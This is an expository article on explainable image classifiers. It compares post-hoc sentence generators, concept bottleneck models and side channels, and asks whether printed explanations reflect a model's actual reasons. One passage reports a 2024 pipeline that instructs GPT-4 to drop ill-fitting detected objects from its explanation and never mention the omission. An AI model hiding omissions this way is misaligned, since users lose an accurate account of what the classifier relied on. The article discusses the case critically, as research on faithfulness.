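# AI systems that output words or images alongside their predictions, and whether these show the reasons

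## What a comprehensible system is, and when its symbols reflect its reasons

Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems output something for people to read or look at along with each prediction. An image classifier, a program that sorts photographs into categories, may print "dog: ears, collar" instead of just "dog". Other systems write a sentence, put a score beside a named feature, outline a region of the picture or show a similar picture from their training data. Here, *symbol* means any such output.

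Most such classifiers are neural networks, which learn millions of numerical settings from examples and do arithmetic that nobody can follow by hand. A network that outputs "dog: ears, collar" may have based its answer on the ears and collar, as a reader would naturally assume, or on the lawn in the background. The output can be the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing how the system produces its symbols and what part, if any, they play in the prediction.

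### Opaque, interpretable and comprehensible systems

Doran, Schulz and Besold (2017), in *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?*, called a system comprehensible if it outputs symbols. They had searched the 2007 to 2016 proceedings of conferences in machine learning, computer vision, language processing and cognitive science for words such as "explain" and "interpret". Researchers used these words for different aims, some to examine a system's mechanism and others to see how a particular input led to its output.

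The paper draws three notions from this. An opaque system makes predictions by a mechanism the user can't learn from, either because the owner keeps it secret or because inspecting it gives no insight. An interpretable system lets a user study how the mathematics turns inputs into outputs. In a regression model, she can compare the weights to see which feature matters most. Doran and colleagues thought that few users could interpret a deep neural network in this sense. A comprehensible system produces symbols that let the user relate properties of the input to the output. Their example is a photograph of a factory, accompanied by the names of objects in it. The user has to draw on her own knowledge to work out why those objects would suggest a factory. Comprehensibility therefore comes in degrees, and the same list of words may satisfy one user and not another.

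The paper compares interpretable and comprehensible systems to a doctor. She gives a patient a diagnosis and the main test findings, without explaining how the tests work. She can outline for other doctors the technical reasoning from symptoms and results to the diagnosis, and they can check it. The paper adds that a simplified account may suit the patient better than a complete one, and that the doctor may leave out worrying details that don't affect treatment.

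The patient assumes that the doctor relied on the findings she mentions, but the definition of a comprehensible system doesn't require the system to have relied on the symbols it outputs. Doran and colleagues state outright that a comprehensible system can be opaque. For example, a system meets their definition if its network labels an image "dog" because of the lawn and a separate program adds the words "ears, collar".

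The 2017 definition resembles an older, stricter one. In 1988 Donald Michie, a British pioneer of machine learning, ranked learning systems at three levels. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) restates them. A weak learner predicts better with more data. A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in explicit symbolic form, such as a rule. An ultra-strong learner also teaches people that rule so well that they outperform others who have studied only the data. Michie's symbols were the learned rule itself, so a person who applied the rule would get the system's predictions. Under the 2017 definition, the symbols accompany a single output and need not have helped produce it.

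Another advantage of Michie's ultra-strong level is that experimenters can test it. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* recounts the first successful trial, in which people could not reliably infer a relational concept from examples but could apply the definition that a program had learned. A recent trial with language models was less successful. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, had language models turn learned logic programs into plain-English advice on choosing the most informative test for a faulty circuit. Three language models, two of which had also written explanations, served as judges. They tended to rate the circuit advice above text from a single model prompted directly. They also rated explanations made in the same way above the hand-crafted templates from earlier studies, which had used a game and the discovery of an algorithm as tasks.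 Of the 144 participants in the analysis, 62 learned with the generated advice, 42 with short texts by experts and 40 with neither. The groups did not differ significantly on circuits or on two related kinds of puzzle. In an exploratory analysis, the expert texts helped participants who had started well on circuits, but the generated advice did not. High ratings from a judge therefore seem to be weak evidence that a reader has learned anything.

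Doran and colleagues worried that if users have to make sense of the symbols themselves, two users with different background knowledge may explain the same decision differently. They proposed a fourth notion, the truly explainable system, which reasons over its symbols itself. A reasoning engine looks up in a knowledge base how the emitted symbols relate to one another and deduces how they bear on the decision. For the dog, the knowledge base might hold that people put collars on pets and that ears of a certain shape belong to dogs. Every user would then get the same argument. But the engine takes the symbols as given, so it would make the same deduction for the network that relied on the lawn.

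Later definitions add the missing condition that an explanation be at least roughly true. Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2020), in *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*, see no practical need to separate interpretable from comprehensible systems. They reason that hidden workings limit how accurately an explanation can describe a model, and they call this accuracy fidelity. On their definition, a model that people cannot interpret becomes explainable only with an explanation that is both understandable and faithful. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (Besold and Uckelman, 2018), by one of the typology's three authors and a new collaborator, requires a practical explanation to be relevant to the question, to help the hearer act in a more informed way, and to be at least roughly true. Besold and Uckelman remark that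 people are good at rationalizing their decisions afterwards, and that we do not generally accept these rationalizations as adequate. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, let either the system or the reader do the reasoning, but require it to be based on a transparent insight into the model. They point out that a justification can tell people why a decision is correct without giving the exact logic behind it.

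The looser 2017 definition is still more useful for comparing real systems. It identifies them by their output and leaves open whether that output is faithful, which is what we need to find out.

### Four places for a symbol

A concept is a feature that people have a word for, such as "collar", and that designers want a model to detect. A concept score is the number the model assigns to a concept for one input. Suppose a classifier scores a photograph 0.9 for ears and 0.8 for collar, and gives "dog" a probability of 0.75. It prints the name of every concept that scores above 0.5, so the user sees "dog: ears, collar". At least four different computations could have produced this output.

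A system may write its symbols after making its prediction. A second program takes the predicted label, such as "dog", usually together with the image, and generates words to accompany it. If those words include "collar", deleting that word cannot change the label, because the classifier has already chosen it. A 2016 bird classifier works this way, writing a sentence about each photograph.

A system may instead compute the symbols in parallel with the prediction. The network first turns the image into a long list of intermediate numbers, called features. One branch computes the label from these features, and another computes the concept scores from the same features. If an experimenter sets the collar score to 0, the word "collar" disappears from the printout, but the probability of "dog" stays at 0.75.

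In another arrangement the symbols come before the prediction and form the only route to it. Concept bottleneck models, which predict named features of a bird or an X-ray first, have this design; the bottleneck is the layer of concept scores through which all information has to pass. Let ears have a weight of 2 and collar a weight of 1, with a constant, the bias, of −1.5. Then

score = 2 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.8 − 1.5 = 1.1

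and the standard logistic formula, probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), turns 1.1 into 0.75. With the collar set to 0 the score falls to 0.3 and the probability to 0.57. Such an edit is an intervention: someone changes a symbol inside the model, or the matching feature in the input, to see whether the prediction changes. Here it does, and by an amount that anyone can work out from the weights.

Finally, the symbols may come before the prediction, but the prediction may also depend on a side channel, a path from the input that bypasses them. Suppose a side channel turns the background of the photograph into the number 0.92, which has a weight of 2, while ears and collar have weights of only 0.2 and 0.1, and the bias is −1. The score is 0.18 + 0.08 + 1.84 − 1, which is again 1.1, and the printed line is the same as before. However, setting the collar to 0 now lowers the probability only from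 0.75 to 0.73.

| Where the system computes its symbols | No edit | Collar set to 0 | Ears and collar set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the prediction | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Beside the prediction, from shared features | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Before the prediction, as the only route | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| Before the prediction, with a side channel | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.70 |

With the side channel, the classifier still answers "dog" after losing everything that it printed as grounds for the answer.

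An experimenter can also leave the symbols alone and paint the collar out of the photograph, which may give a different result. If the words and the label are computed separately from shared features, removing the collar may lower both the collar score and the probability of "dog", since both depend on features that respond to collars. The word "collar" then names something that affected the prediction, although the word itself had no effect. So a symbol can be faithful wherever it sits in the system, but its position determines how much the design guarantees. Even a bottleneck guarantees only that the prediction comes from the scores taken together, and a single score may still have a weight close to zero.

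Designers of systems that explain themselves in sentences face the same choice. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) compares four ways of combining an explanation with a language task. In two of them, the model produces the explanation alongside the answer, as an extra task. In the other two, the program that answers receives the explanation as input. Within each pair, one version writes the explanation to fit a given answer and the other writes it from the question alone. In the version that writes the explanation from the question alone and feeds it to the answering program, that program also receives the question, which amounts to a side channel. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (2020) examines a stricter pipeline, which it calls "faithful-by-construction", where the answer comes only from the written rationale. The pipeline's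 rationales, written from the input alone, were of lower quality than those the model produced with its predicted answer, and the pipeline's good performance did not carry over to a harder set of commonsense questions.

Designers of image classifiers face the same pressure to improve accuracy. A list of concepts seldom holds all the information a task needs, so designers add a side channel to supply the rest. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, measured how much such models rely on it. They replace the side channel's value with one that does not depend on the input, and calculate the share of inputs for which the predicted label stays the same. In the dog example, if the replacement value were 0.3, the score would drop to −0.14 and the probability to 0.47. The label would change, so this photograph would not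 count toward that share.

Debot and Marra tested several designs on photographs of celebrities, where the labeled concepts are not enough for the task, and on adding two handwritten digits, where they are. Models trained only for accuracy relied on the side channel in both tasks, including models that could have computed the sums from the concepts alone. Adding a training penalty for disagreement between predictions made with and without the side channel reduced this reliance, and users could choose how much accuracy to give up for the reduction. In one simple model that classified faces as young or not, the largest weights moved from unnamed numbers to concepts such as gray hair, while accuracy stayed at about 85%.

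A side channel can also make up for a formula that is too simple. For example, a label might apply when exactly one of two concepts is present. A weighted sum of the two concept scores cannot express this rule, so a model that uses such a sum will pass the needed combinations through the side channel, even though the concepts contain all the information. A simple final formula also does not prove that the concepts matter. If a single unnamed number already encodes the answer, the user can see from the weights that the prediction comes from that number, but will still not know what it stands for.

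Changing a model's concept scores can expose this kind of bypass. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which a model ignores its concepts and changing them has no effect on the output. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) tests models by both correcting wrong scores and corrupting right ones. If the prediction goes through the concepts, the corrections should make it more accurate and the corruptions should make it less accurate.

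### Faithful and plausible

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two qualities that researchers had often conflated. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. A single symbol is faithful if it reflects what the prediction depended on. They give the example of a text generator that is trained on explanations written by people and runs after the prediction. Its explanations are plausible but not guaranteed to be faithful, because it learns what a person would say about such a case. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome when a judge consults a model about the risk that someone will reoffend, because the judge will take it for the model's reasoning.

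For years researchers graded generated explanations by how closely they resembled human ones. Hase and colleagues show that this can reward an explanation that doesn't support the system's answer. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a cat "dog", and the accompanying text mentions whiskers. The text scores well because a person explaining the correct answer would also mention whiskers, but it supports an answer the classifier didn't give. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) argues against even aiming for plausibility, because people who ask for an explanation want to understand how the system decided, not to be persuaded that it decided correctly.

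An explanation can help people do their work without showing how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its output is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the output when words were highlighted and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model worked. Jacovi and Goldberg are equally wary of claims that a design is inherently interpretable, which they think should be tested like any other claim.

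Researchers therefore test faithfulness on the model itself. One common method erases the parts of an input that an explanation marks as important and checks whether the prediction changes, or erases the unimportant parts and checks that it does not. No such test can establish complete faithfulness, because an explanation simplifies what it explains and the two will always differ on some input. Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to ask how faithful a method is, and on which tasks and inputs. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, notes that researchers still rely on indirect measures of faithfulness that rest on different assumptions, and that the results can vary by task and model.

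### Three questions about any symbol

We need separate evidence that a symbol is true of the input, that the prediction depends on it, and that a reader takes it to mean what the model uses it for, because a system can do well on any one of these and badly on the others.

Whether "collar" is true of the photograph is the easiest question to check, since anyone can look. For a whole model, researchers compute concept accuracy, which is how often the model's concept scores agree with people's labels. High concept accuracy is possible in every row of the table above, including those where the words have no effect on the prediction.

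Testing whether a prediction depends on a symbol requires an intervention, which means changing the symbol and checking whether the prediction changes. A prediction can depend on a false symbol as well as a true one. If a dog wears a red scarf and a bottleneck model gives "collar" a score of 0.8, the mistaken score raises the probability of "dog" exactly as a correct one would.

If the model's "collar" score responds to any bright band around a neck, a user who takes "collar" to mean a leather strap will misjudge what the classifier would do with a scarf, even if every collar in the test photographs got the right score. One measure of how well users understand a system is simulatability, or how well an observer can predict its output. Hase and colleagues note that an observer may succeed without learning anything from the explanation, by guessing from the input or because the explanation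 restates the answer. They therefore measure how much more often the observer is right with the explanation than without it, separately for explanations that reveal the answer and those that do not, and average the two results. Separating them matters because, by their estimate, human explanations revealed the answer about 85% of the time in one dataset and 97% in another.

The evidence on these questions is uneven. *Symbols and Neurons*, a July 2026 review by Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, covers 273 studies that combine deep learning with symbols such as rules, logic and named concepts. The studies used widely different evaluation methods, and few involved human subjects. The review lists measuring causal faithfulness at scale as an open problem.

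A symbol can pass on all three counts and still name a poor reason. In the bottleneck example, the dog wears a collar, the prediction depends on the collar score, and we can assume the score means what the reader thinks it means. But a collar is not part of a dog. It is what *Salient ImageNet* (2021) calls a spurious attribute, something that tends to occur with an object without being part of it. With the weights given earlier, a cat that scores 0.6 for ears and 0 for collar gets a 0.43 probability of being a dog, and the classifier does not call it one. If the cat wears a collar that scores 0.8, the probability rises to 0.62.

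Real classifiers make this kind of mistake. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) reports one that confidently answers "hummingbird" for pictures of a bird feeder with no hummingbird in them. *SpurLens* (2025) looked for similar errors in models that handle both images and text, by comparing how well they recognized an object with and without its usual surroundings. The presence of ski tracks changed recognition of a dog sled by 28 percentage points for Llama 3.2, 23 for GPT-4o mini, and under 3 for Qwen2-VL, all released in 2024.

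In such cases, a symbol that reflects the classifier's actual reason is more useful, even though that reason is poor. A user who reads "collar" can think of testing the classifier on cats that wear collars. If the classifier had printed "ears, muzzle" instead, she would probably have found the list more convincing and had no cause to run that test.

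## A bird classifier that writes a sentence about each photograph

*Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Akata and colleagues, 2016) presents a system that names the species of bird in a photograph, adds "because" and describes the bird. For a Kentucky warbler, it describes a yellow bird with a black cheek patch and a black crown. The classifier picks the species before the system produces any of these words, and the system puts "because" in front of every description. The word therefore doesn't show that the cheek patch was the classifier's reason, though a reader would naturally take it that way.

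### How the system produces a sentence

The photographs come from Caltech-UCSD Birds 200-2011 (CUB), a collection of 11,788 images of 200 North American species. Many of the species look alike, so a description such as "a white bird with gray wings" fits several. Other researchers had already collected five sentences about each image from people who described the bird in detail without naming it. Nobody asked these people what set the species apart, and they sometimes left it out. For example, not everyone who described a bronzed cowbird mentioned its striking red eyes.

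The system has two main parts, a classifier and a writer. The classifier identifies the right species 84% of the time. Just before its final step, it represents the photograph as 8,192 numerical features. The writer receives these features and the predicted species. It consists of two recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time and carry information forward. The first network takes in the previous word. The second combines the first network's output with the image features and the species, and assigns a probability to every word in the vocabulary. The system draws the next word at random according to these probabilities, and continues until it draws a marker that ends the sentence.

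The model that writes the sentences receives the species as a list of numbers. Hendricks and colleagues made this list by averaging a language model's internal states over sentences about that species, so it already contains information about how people describe such birds.

The sentence generator receives the same image features as the classifier's final step, but not the weights that step uses to predict a species from them.

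### Training for accuracy and for specificity

Hendricks and colleagues wanted sentences that fit the photograph and also distinguish the species. For the first aim they used a relevance loss, a number that training tries to make small:

L_R = −(1/N) Σₙ Σₜ log p(wₜ₊₁ | w₀, …, wₜ, I, C)

Here I is the image, C the species, N the number of examples in a training batch, and w₀, w₁ and so on the words of a human description. (The paper omits the minus sign, which the formula needs if training is to minimize it.) The writer predicts each word of the description from the words before it. If it gives the right word a probability of 0.5, that word adds 0.69 to the sum; at 0.9, it adds 0.11.

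This loss does not discourage vague sentences. Hendricks and colleagues therefore added a discriminative reward, R(w) = p(C | w), which is the probability that a separate network assigns to the true species given only the generated sentence w. This network, trained on the human descriptions, identified the species from a new description only 22% of the time, possibly because many descriptions fit several birds. The reward applies to a whole sentence because "black" and "red eye" each fit many species but together point to the bronzed cowbird. Training minimizes L_R − λE[R(w)], where E[R(w)] is the average reward over the sentences the model might generate and λ sets the reward's weight.

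The reward creates a technical difficulty. Training adjusts a network by calculating its gradient, which gives the effect of a tiny change in each weight. A tiny change shifts the word probabilities smoothly, but a sentence already drawn from them either stays the same or jumps to a different one, so its reward has no usable gradient. There are also far too many possible sentences to average over them all. Hendricks and colleagues turned to REINFORCE, an algorithm from reinforcement learning, which relies on this identity:

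∇E[R(w)] = E[R(w) ∇log p(w)]

The system can compute the right-hand side using only sampled sentences, their rewards and the gradient of their log-probabilities. Suppose the writer could produce just two sentences, one that mentions a red eye, with probability 0.2 and reward 0.6, and a vaguer one, with probability 0.8 and reward 0.1. Shifting probability from the vaguer sentence to the red-eye one raises the average reward at a rate of 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. REINFORCE estimates this rate from samples. Each red-eye sentence contributes 0.6/0.2 = 3 and each vague one contributes −0.1/0.8 = −0.125. They are sampled 20% and 80% of the time, so the average is again 0.5. Training therefore makes the red-eye sentence more likely.

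This reward does not depend on the image classifier. A sentence about a cowbird's red eye gets a high reward if the sentence classifier can identify the species from it, even if the image classifier relied on the shape of the wing.

### What the evaluation measured

Hendricks and colleagues compared the full system with versions that lacked the image, the label or the reward. They used two standard metrics to measure how closely each sentence matched human descriptions of the same photograph. METEOR counts matching words, including synonyms, and CIDEr counts matching phrases, giving more weight to rare ones. For class rank, they ranked all 200 species by how similar their human descriptions were to the sentence and recorded the position of the true species. Two experienced bird watchers also looked at 91 photographs and ranked the sentences from five of the versions by how well they explained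 the species.

| Writer's input | Reward used | METEOR | CIDEr | Class rank (lower is better) | Bird watchers' mean rank (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | No | 27.9 | 43.8 | 15.82 | 2.92 |
| Image | No | 27.7 | 42.0 | 24.43 | 3.11 |
| Image and label | No | 28.1 | 44.7 | 17.69 | 2.97 |
| Image | Yes | 28.8 | 51.9 | 19.80 | 3.22 |
| Label | Yes | 28.6 | 51.7 | 15.5 | not ranked |
| Image and label | Yes | 29.2 | 56.7 | 13.12 | 2.78 |

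The full system did best on every measure, but its lead in the bird watchers' rankings was small. They ranked five sentences, so the overall average rank had to be 3. The system's sentences averaged 2.78, compared with 2.92 for sentences written from the label alone, which are the same for every photograph of a species.

The overlap scores are also weaker evidence than they seem. The label-only model with the reward, reported in the conference version of *Generating Visual Explanations*, scored 51.7 on CIDEr without using the photograph. An ordinary captioning model that used the photograph but not the label scored only 42.0. A sentence can evidently resemble what people wrote about a picture just by describing a typical member of the species.

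The conference version adds a test in which online workers read a generated sentence and picked the matching photograph from a pair. At least four of the five workers chose correctly for 56% of the full system's sentences and 52% of the captioning model's. This test comes closer to measuring whether a sentence is informative about the bird, but it still doesn't measure whether the sentence is informative about the classifier.

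None of these measures tests whether the classifier used the features in the sentence. Nobody removed a red eye from a photograph to see whether the predicted species changed. The automatic scores in the conference version also cover only photographs that the classifier got right, because it was unclear whether the best sentence for a mistake should resemble descriptions of the true species or of the predicted one. (Including the mistakes did not change the overall pattern.)

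### Justification instead of introspection

Hendricks and colleagues distinguish *introspection* explanations, which describe how a model arrived at its output, from *justification* explanations, which describe how the visible evidence fits that output. Their example of introspection is "This is a Western Grebe because filter 2 has a high activation"; a justification would mention the bird's red eyes. They chose justification over introspection because it may be more useful to people who know little about computer vision, who can check the color of an eye without knowing what a filter is. They also cite earlier work suggesting that people are more likely to trust a system that can justify its predictions.

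This is a reasonable case if the user wants to learn about birds. It is much weaker if she wants to decide whether to believe the classifier, because the system also justifies wrong answers. In one example, the classifier mistook a Laysan albatross for a cactus wren, and the sentence described a brown and white spotted bird with a long pointed beak. Hendricks and colleagues observe that such sentences often mention what the photograph and the wrong species have in common. These shared features might have caused the mistake, or the classifier might never have used them. Either way, the sentence gives the user a reason to accept the wrong answer.

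Vedantam, Bengio and colleagues (2017), in *Context-aware Captions from Context-agnostic Supervision*, describe the 2016 sentences as "post-hoc rationalizations". They argue that a good justification depends on which species the bird is being compared with. A long beak distinguishes a hummingbird from most birds, but does little to distinguish one hummingbird from another. Their method takes a rival species as an extra input and avoids words that would suit the rival equally well. Adding it to the 2016 system raised that system's score for overlap with human justifications written for specific pairs of species from 20.4 to 21.5. The method explains the difference between two species that the user supplies, so it doesn't need the classifier's prediction.

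### The label-swap test

The label strongly influences the sentence, as tests with wrong labels show. Hendricks and colleagues ran the writer on photographs of a Baltimore oriole, a cliff swallow and a painted bunting, pairing each photograph with each of the three species names. Given the name of the painted bunting, a brightly multicolored bird, the writer described the swallow as having a red belly and a blue head, and the oriole as having a red belly, a green head and a yellow throat. Both sentences included colors that were absent from the photograph.

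The paper concludes that the photograph still had some influence, because red and yellow are not far from the oriole's actual yellow-orange. But the photograph of the real painted bunting produced exactly the same sentence with that label, so the label alone could explain the wording. Two photographs of downy woodpeckers are better evidence for the conclusion. The full system mentioned a red spot on the head only for the bird that had one, while the label-only version mentioned it for both.

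The label swap changes the prediction to see what happens to the words, which is the reverse of a test of faithfulness. Three photographs are too few to show how often the writer adds colors that aren't in the photograph, but they do show that a wrong label can lead it to give false evidence for that label.

### Checking each phrase against the photograph

Even a correct label can lead the system to mention a feature that is typical of the species but missing from the picture. Hendricks, Hu and colleagues (2017), in *Grounding Visual Explanations (Extended Abstract)*, give the example of a pigeon guillemot whose black beak the 2016 system described as orange. *Grounding Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Hu and colleagues, 2018) describes their solution in full, which keeps the 2016 sentence generator and adds a check on its output.

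The writer produces 100 candidate sentences for a photograph. A simple program extracts phrases such as "red beak" from them. A grounding model, which matches phrases to parts of an image, then draws a box around the best match for each phrase and scores the match. These scores are hard to compare, since a correctly located "yellow belly" may score lower than a "yellow eye" because a belly has a less definite outline. Another network, the phrase critic, therefore turns the phrases, regions and scores into one score for the whole sentence. The system discards sentences to which the writer assigns a low probability, which tend to be ungrammatical, and outputs the highest-scoring sentence that remains.

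To train the critic, the researchers paired true descriptions with altered ones, in which a "red head" might become a "black head". The loss for each pair is

max(0, S_false − S_true + 1)

so it falls to zero once the true sentence scores at least one point higher than the false one. Altered descriptions made better training material than descriptions of other birds, which were often too obviously wrong or happened to fit the photograph as well.

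Online workers then judged the phrases for 2,000 test photographs. Every phrase was correct in 62% of the sentences that the critic selected, compared with 52% when the system chose the most fluent candidate. (The figures in the paper's running text are slightly lower, at 60% and 51%.) One of the selected sentences described a bird as having a red beak, when its beak was black and it was holding a red fruit.

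This repair addresses whether the words are true of the photograph, but not whether the prediction depends on what they describe, because the critic has no access to the classifier's calculations. The paper calls the sentences "rationalizations". Workers found that adding boxes made an explanation more informative in 42% of cases, but the boxes could mislead users about the classifier's reasons, because a box marks where the grounding model located a phrase, not where the classifier found its evidence.

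The same limit applies to the system's sentences about why a bird is not some other species. To explain why a crested auklet is not a red-faced cormorant, the system finds the cormorant feature that most clearly fails the critic's check and writes that the bird does not have a long flat bill. It never tests whether a long flat bill would have changed the classifier's answer.

### Building the sentence from the classifier's neurons

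*Faithful and Plausible Natural Language Explanations for Image Classification* (Wojciechowski, Lango and Dušek, 2024) describes a pipeline that uses an existing classifier's own calculations to explain its predictions, without retraining it. A method called layer-wise relevance propagation works backward from the predicted class and divides the credit for it among the network's neurons, the small units that respond to patterns in the image. The pipeline keeps the ten neurons with the most credit. For each one, the program MILAN finds the training images that activate it most strongly and writes a phrase about what they show, such as "water". The pipeline also records where in the photograph the neuron responded. The language model GPT-4 then turns the phrases and positions into a short text.

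The researchers tested the texts in experiments with ResNet18, a small classifier that was right only 41% of the time on ImageNet, a large collection of varied photographs. In one experiment, people read an explanation and covered the parts of the photograph it mentioned, up to half of the image. In another, they used the explanation to choose up to five neurons from a list of MILAN's phrases, and the researchers switched those neurons off. The table gives the share of cases in which the predicted class changed.

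| Source of the explanation | Named parts of the image covered | Chosen neurons switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Image captioning model | 50% | 20% |
| NLX-GPT, a model that writes explanations | 60% | 19% |
| The 2024 pipeline | 88% | 66% |

This is direct evidence, missing from the 2016 evaluation, that the predictions depended on what the texts described. The size of the advantage is harder to interpret because the pipeline's texts were much longer, so readers may have covered more of the image. The texts also contained MILAN's own phrases, which must have made it easier to find the right neurons on MILAN's list. When people covered everything except the parts mentioned, the prediction still changed in 66% of cases, so those parts were often not enough to produce the original prediction.

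A more serious problem is that GPT-4 is instructed to leave out detected objects that do not fit the predicted class, such as animal heads for the class "dentist", and never to mention the omission. If the classifier relied on something irrelevant, GPT-4 would remove the phrase that could reveal this. The last step thus makes the text somewhat less faithful in order to make it more plausible. Wojciechowski and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations are not completely faithful, but attribute this to occasional errors in choosing and naming the neurons.

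A phrase that describes a neuron well can also describe the photograph badly. The text for one photograph of a volcano includes the phrase "gusher of water", with a suggestion that this could be lava. The neuron presumably responds to both water and lava, but a reader who sees only the word "water" would misunderstand what the classifier had detected. The pipeline mainly addresses the question of dependence, and doesn't establish whether its words are true of the image or whether readers understand them as intended.

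A later method, *CAuSE* (Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025), generates explanations from the internal state of a classifier that handles images and text together. During training, a copy of the classifier's final layers receives the explanation and has to reproduce the original's answer. The two answers must still match after the researchers replace some internal values in both the copy and the original with values from another input. This training favors explanations that lead to whatever the classifier answered, whereas the 2016 reward favored sentences that revealed the true species. However, the copy receives the numerical scores behind the words instead of the finished sentence, so it could use information that a human reader never gets.

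Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*, object to tests that cover parts of an image, because covering a snake hides both its body and its scaly texture and cannot show which of them mattered. Their method, FaithTrace, scores phrases separately. It starts with 130 candidates for each prediction, written by other AI models. With the help of CLIP, a model that relates images to text, it finds the change in the classifier's features that would make them match a phrase better. It then calculates how quickly that change would raise the score of the predicted class:

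influence = ∇g(z) · v

In this formula, z is the classifier's features, g is the class score, and v is the direction of the change, scaled to length 1. Suppose there are only two features, and the class score rises by 2 for each unit of the first and by 1 for each unit of the second. If "orange plumage" corresponds to the direction (0.6, 0.8), its influence is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. FaithTrace outputs the phrases with the highest influence.

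For a brambling, an orange-breasted finch, two earlier methods produced "feeding on ground" and "birdseed", while FaithTrace produced "orange mottled plumage". When a classifier mistook a jay for a little blue heron, FaithTrace's top phrase was "wetland habitat", and most of the herons in the training photographs were in wetlands. The 2016 system would probably have described the jay in terms that suited a heron. FaithTrace also scored far better than the earlier methods in the paper's numerical comparisons, but these use the same influence calculation that FaithTrace uses to choose its phrases. The calculation shows what would happen if the features moved further toward "wetland habitat", so a high value does not by itself prove that the jay's photograph showed a wetland.

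## Bird and X-ray models that predict named features first

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes models that score named features, such as "bone spur" or "black wings", and then predict the label from those scores alone. A radiologist who sees the grade "severe arthritis" can change the bone spur score to check whether the model would still give that grade if the X-ray showed no bone spur. The 2016 bird system did not allow this kind of check, because its classifier chose the species before the system produced any words.

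The idea of predicting named features first goes back at least to 2009, when Kumar and colleagues used classifiers for visible attributes to compare faces, and Lampert and colleagues used them to identify animals. Attributes are especially useful when training pictures are scarce, because a model that has learned "striped" from tigers can apply it to zebras. Neural networks that went straight from image to label soon became more accurate, and researchers came to believe that using readable features made models less accurate. Koh and colleagues wanted to find out whether this was still true.

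### From image to concepts to label

The model consists of two functions. One, g, takes an image x and returns a score for each concept. The other, f, takes those scores and returns the prediction:

ŷ = f(g(x))

To build such a model, Koh and colleagues resized one layer of an ordinary neural network to have one unit per concept. They then added a training penalty for any difference between a unit's output and people's labels for its concept. The model needs those labels only during training.

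Since f receives only the scores, two images with the same scores always get the same prediction, however badly g works. The design doesn't guarantee that a score is correct, or that g computed it from the right part of the image. Because g receives the whole image, it may compute the "black wings" score from the beak or from the water behind the bird.

An edit gives the user information about the model that may not hold for real knees. Koh and colleagues imagine a kind of swelling that often accompanies arthritis but doesn't cause it. A model can use a swelling score to predict the arthritis grade, and correcting a wrong score can improve the prediction, even though reducing the swelling in a patient's knee wouldn't change the arthritis.

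### Three ways to train the model

Each training example has an image xᵢ, a label yᵢ and a set of concept labels cᵢ, with cᵢⱼ the label for concept j. Let L_C be the penalty for a wrong concept score and L_Y the penalty for a wrong prediction. Independent training fits the two functions separately:

g minimizes Σᵢ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ)

f minimizes Σᵢ L_Y(f(cᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f learns from people's concept labels, although in use it will receive the scores from g. Sequential training fits g in the same way, but then fits f to the scores that g produces:

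f minimizes Σᵢ L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ)

Suppose people label bone spurs as 0 or 1, and g gives real spurs a score of only about 0.6. Sequential training fits f to g's scores, so f treats 0.6 as a strong sign of a spur. Independent training fits f to the human labels, which are only 0 or 1, so f treats 0.6 as uncertain.

Joint training fits both functions at once by minimizing

Σᵢ [L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ)]

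λ sets how much the concept penalty counts in the sum that training minimizes. Suppose a change to g lowers the prediction penalty by 0.05 and raises the total concept penalty by 0.2. If λ is 1, the sum rises by 0.15, so training avoids the change. If λ is 0.01, the sum falls by 0.048, so training makes the change, and the scores match their named concepts less closely. As λ approaches 0, the model becomes an ordinary network, and as λ grows very large, the result approaches that of sequential training.

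Koh and colleagues chose λ = 1 for X-rays and λ = 0.01 for birds, the values that gave the most accurate predictions while keeping concept accuracy high. The two values are hard to compare because the tasks use different penalties and the bird model sums errors over many more concepts.

### Accuracy on X-rays and birds

The X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study of people who had knee arthritis or were at high risk of it. Each of the 36,369 data points covered one knee of one patient at one visit. The models predicted the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, a standard measure of severity, on a scale from 0 to 3. The ten concepts described findings such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, which radiologists use to assign the grade. The bird models used the same CUB photographs as the 2016 system, with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing color and beak shape.

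In the table, the X-ray error is the root mean square error, the square root of the average squared difference between the predicted and true grades. The bird error is the share of photographs for which the model predicted the wrong species. The standard model has the same layers as the bottleneck models but no concept penalty.

| Model | X-ray grade error | Bird species error | Bird concept error |
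|---|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 0.240 | 0.034 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 0.243 | 0.034 |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 0.199 | 0.031 |
| Standard | 0.441 | 0.175 | 0.093 |
| Multitask | 0.425 | 0.162 | not reported |

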